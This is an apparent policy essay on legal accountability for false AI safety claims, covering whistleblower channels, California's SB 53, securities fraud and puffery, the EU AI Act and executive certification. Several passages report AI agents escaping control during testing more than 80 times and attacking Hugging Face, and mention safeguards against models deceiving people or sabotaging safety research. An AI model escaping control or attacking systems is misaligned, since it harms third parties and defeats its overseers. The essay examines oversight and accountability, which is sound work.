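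California also protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their managers, but rushing a safety test is often legal. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this point in their June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports about security weaknesses and about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Workers could seek reinstatement and double their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. But the bill covers reports to managers, regulators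 and Congress, so workers would still take a risk by talking to a private evaluator.

### Protecting secrets and warnings together

OpenAI has good reason to worry about its secrets being stolen. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. A company facing such threats can't let every employee decide alone which files to share outside it, because even a well-meaning employee may not realise that a test log would help a thief.

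Some OpenAI employees wanted more secrecy, complaining that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps much of it outside that repository. This makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice when an executive's statement is false. The more a company restricts information internally, the more it needs a safe way for employees who still have access to report problems.

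The "Right to Warn" letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. It asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. At OpenAI in early 2026, the two employees' warnings reached executives who also had a release date to meet, so an internal hotline alone would not have been enough.

A better channel would lead to a small outside office with secure systems and technically trained staff. Any employee or contractor could show it confidential records without breaking their contract. The office would have the right to ask the company for related files, and would send its findings to the regulator and to directors who do not work for the company. The public would learn what kind of problem the office had found and whether the company had fixed it, but would not see the code or the test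 questions. Anyone who sent the same records to a competitor would have no protection.

Employees who work with evaluators need a written list of what they may share and a named person who can quickly answer questions about anything else. If there had been such a list, Korbak and OpenAI could have compared his messages with it.

Anonymity will sometimes fail. If only three people knew about a skipped test, for example, their manager can guess who reported it. A company should therefore have to give written reasons to anyone who has used the channel or worked with an evaluator before dismissing them, and let independent directors examine the evidence. It could still suspend a suspected spy's access immediately, while the directors review the case.

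## What the law does about false safety statements

Employees and auditors can expose a false safety assurance, but only courts and regulators can fine the company that gave it. Some laws let them punish a company after it makes a false statement, and others require an outsider to check the facts beforehand. The United States relies mainly on punishment, while the European Union has begun to require some outside checks.

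### California's ban on false statements

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires safety frameworks and bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, from making such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks.

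California's ban covers more than published documents, so a remark in an interview could violate it if a court attributed the remark to the company. But the ban would not cover an executive who wrongly told parents that a chatbot was safe for teenagers, because the harm would not be catastrophic as the act defines it. Any liability would have to come from another law.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who unknowingly repeats a colleague's mistake is acting in good faith, but may not be acting reasonably if checking the records would have revealed the mistake. The act can therefore apply to careless leaders as well as dishonest ones.

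A large developer that breaks the ban faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers must obey the ban too, but the act sets no penalty for them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, for instance by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and adding the good-faith exception.

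A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of what a $1.4 trillion company is worth. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity ability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

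Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have introduced these safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that this model could not, though OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

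The complaint is weak as an accusation of deception, because OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card. The accusation that OpenAI broke its own rule is more serious, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework. A sincere misreading would therefore not excuse a breach. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule's wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

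The dispute also exposes a weakness in the act. Companies write the frameworks that bind them, so a company with a vaguely worded framework can more easily argue that it complied.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This was presumably because the attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI had once opposed the act, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing.

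On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's business and its Foundation. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it deliberately removed safeguards from the models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

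OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

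Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he describes. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total could be large because a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI could therefore face greater liability under the older law than under SB 53.

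The deception claim will depend on OpenAI's exact words. If OpenAI called its monitoring "robust", it can argue that the word is too vague to be false. If it said that staff watched every test, the state can check that against the logs. The state can use OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June to help show that monitoring failed, but not that every earlier statement about monitoring was misleading.

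Florida has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the grounds include fraudulent misrepresentation, and civil penalties could reach $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges, but has not yet proved, that the defendants falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Three weeks before Florida sued, Altman testified in Musk's case that he was honest and trustworthy.

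### Facts, opinions and vague praise

A company generally breaks consumer-protection law if it makes a statement that would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A regulator does not usually have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Securities law protects investors, but they must prove more than a false statement to win a fraud case. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that a statement was false or misleading about a *material* fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The investor must also show that the speaker knew the truth or recklessly disregarded it, and that the deception caused a loss.

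Courts dismiss many lawsuits over companies' vague praise of themselves, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna over general statements about its commitment to obeying the rules. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that safety came first and published low accident rates in support. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the rates were false. A judge let their case proceed despite Massey's puffery defence, and it settled for $265 million.

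An opinion can also mislead investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that a sincere opinion may imply that the speaker has some reasonable basis for it. If an executive says "we believe the model is safe" but nobody has tested it, investors may have a claim. In *Macquarie* (2024), however, the court held that Rule 10b-5 covers omissions that make a statement misleading, but not pure silence. An executive can therefore comply with the rule without being fully candid.

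| Sample sentence | Securities fraud | Consumer protection | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority." | Usually puffery, unless the company backs it with false figures | Usually puffery | Hard to prove materially false |
| "Every model we released this year passed our safety review first." | A factual claim; the investor must show that any exception was material and that the speaker knew of it or was reckless | Can be deceptive even if the speaker did not know of the exception | Covered if the review concerns catastrophic risk or the framework; sincere and reasonable mistakes are exempt |
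| "We believe our test systems can contain our most capable models." | An opinion, but misleading if the speaker leaves out known escapes | Can be deceptive for the same reason | Covered if it concerns catastrophic risk; hard to call reasonable after several escapes |

### What changes when a company sells shares

Anthropic took on stricter duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that anyone knew it was false. Directors can also be personally liable unless they investigated reasonably and believed the statement, so they have a strong reason to check what managers tell them.

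Federal law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Federal appeals courts have let investors sue companies over misleading warnings that described a risk as something that could happen when it already had.

In November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. The earlier version said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The risk of being sued over an outdated warning may have encouraged the change.

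OpenAI has put off its own public offering and remains private. Rule 10b-5 already covers sales of its shares to private investors, so lying to them about safety could be fraud. But OpenAI does not yet have to publish regular reports for investors.

In either case, securities law compensates investors who lose money but not people harmed by a model. If a false safety statement never affects the share price, shareholders will have little to sue over.

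### Requiring outside checks in advance

An earlier version of California's SB 53, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety rules. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed, so developers now have to describe how they use outside assessors but do not have to hire an auditor.

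Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it closer to California's act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Unlike Illinois, New York does not require an independent audit. Critics of the Illinois requirement doubt that enough qualified auditors exist.

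The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test such a model. Independent testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

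Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum is $300 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

These powers are much stronger than California's, but the outside evaluators mainly test models. They might not discover that a manager had exempted a release from review, so an executive's claim about company practice could still go unchecked.

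### Making the chief executive sign

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the systems that bring them information, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. Another section makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false certificate.

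Research on certification has produced mixed results. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied large companies whose leaders had to swear to their accounts in the summer of 2002. They found no unusual movement in share prices, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. But Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of large bank holding companies rose when their leaders certified. A signature may be worth more at banks because outsiders find their finances difficult to judge, and AI laboratories are at least as opaque.

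Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting less after the 2002 act, but more often changed business decisions, such as how much to spend on research, to reach their targets. Congress had introduced many reforms at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of certification. It still suggests that if AI executives had to certify that every model passed its safety review, some might make the review easier to pass.

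Certification also doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, who ran the health-care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. He said that subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a later civil case found him liable for about $2.9 billion.

A safety certificate would need to be much more specific than "our models are safe". It might read:

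> I have read the attached list of this quarter's releases. To my knowledge it is complete and marks every release that skipped or failed a safety review. I have told the board's safety committee and our auditor about every written objection from the testers.

A chief executive would need a system that recorded releases and objections to sign such a statement honestly, and an auditor would have to test whether the list of exceptions was complete. The law would also have to define "release" and "safety review". It should penalise executives for hiding an exception but not for listing one, because a penalty for listing exceptions would give them a reason not to look for any.

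### Whether penalties make executives say less

A company can avoid making false statements by saying less. Contributors to an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another thought the penalty for false statements did more good than harm as long as companies also had to disclose enough detail.

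The less reliable speaker in the earlier example claims 49 of 50 real safety practices and 25 of 50 unreal ones. If a strict penalty made this speaker so cautious that they claimed only 25 real practices and 2 unreal ones, listeners could be about 93% confident in each claim, up from 66%. But the speaker would be silent about the other 73 practices, of which 25 exist, so listeners would know little about any of those. Before the penalty, silence almost always meant that a practice was missing.

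Mandatory disclosure solves this problem if the questions are specific. If the speaker had to answer yes or no about all 100 practices, and still lied about only 2, listeners could be 96% confident in a "yes" and fully confident in a "no". SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments but, as the committee's analysis acknowledges, sets no particular standards for them, so a company can comply with a summary too general to be proved false.

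Companies may challenge more detailed requirements in court. In December 2025 xAI sued over a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Release dates and records of who approved a model reveal much less than training data about how to build one. A law that required those facts for every release would leave companies little room for vague praise, and anyone could see which facts were missing.
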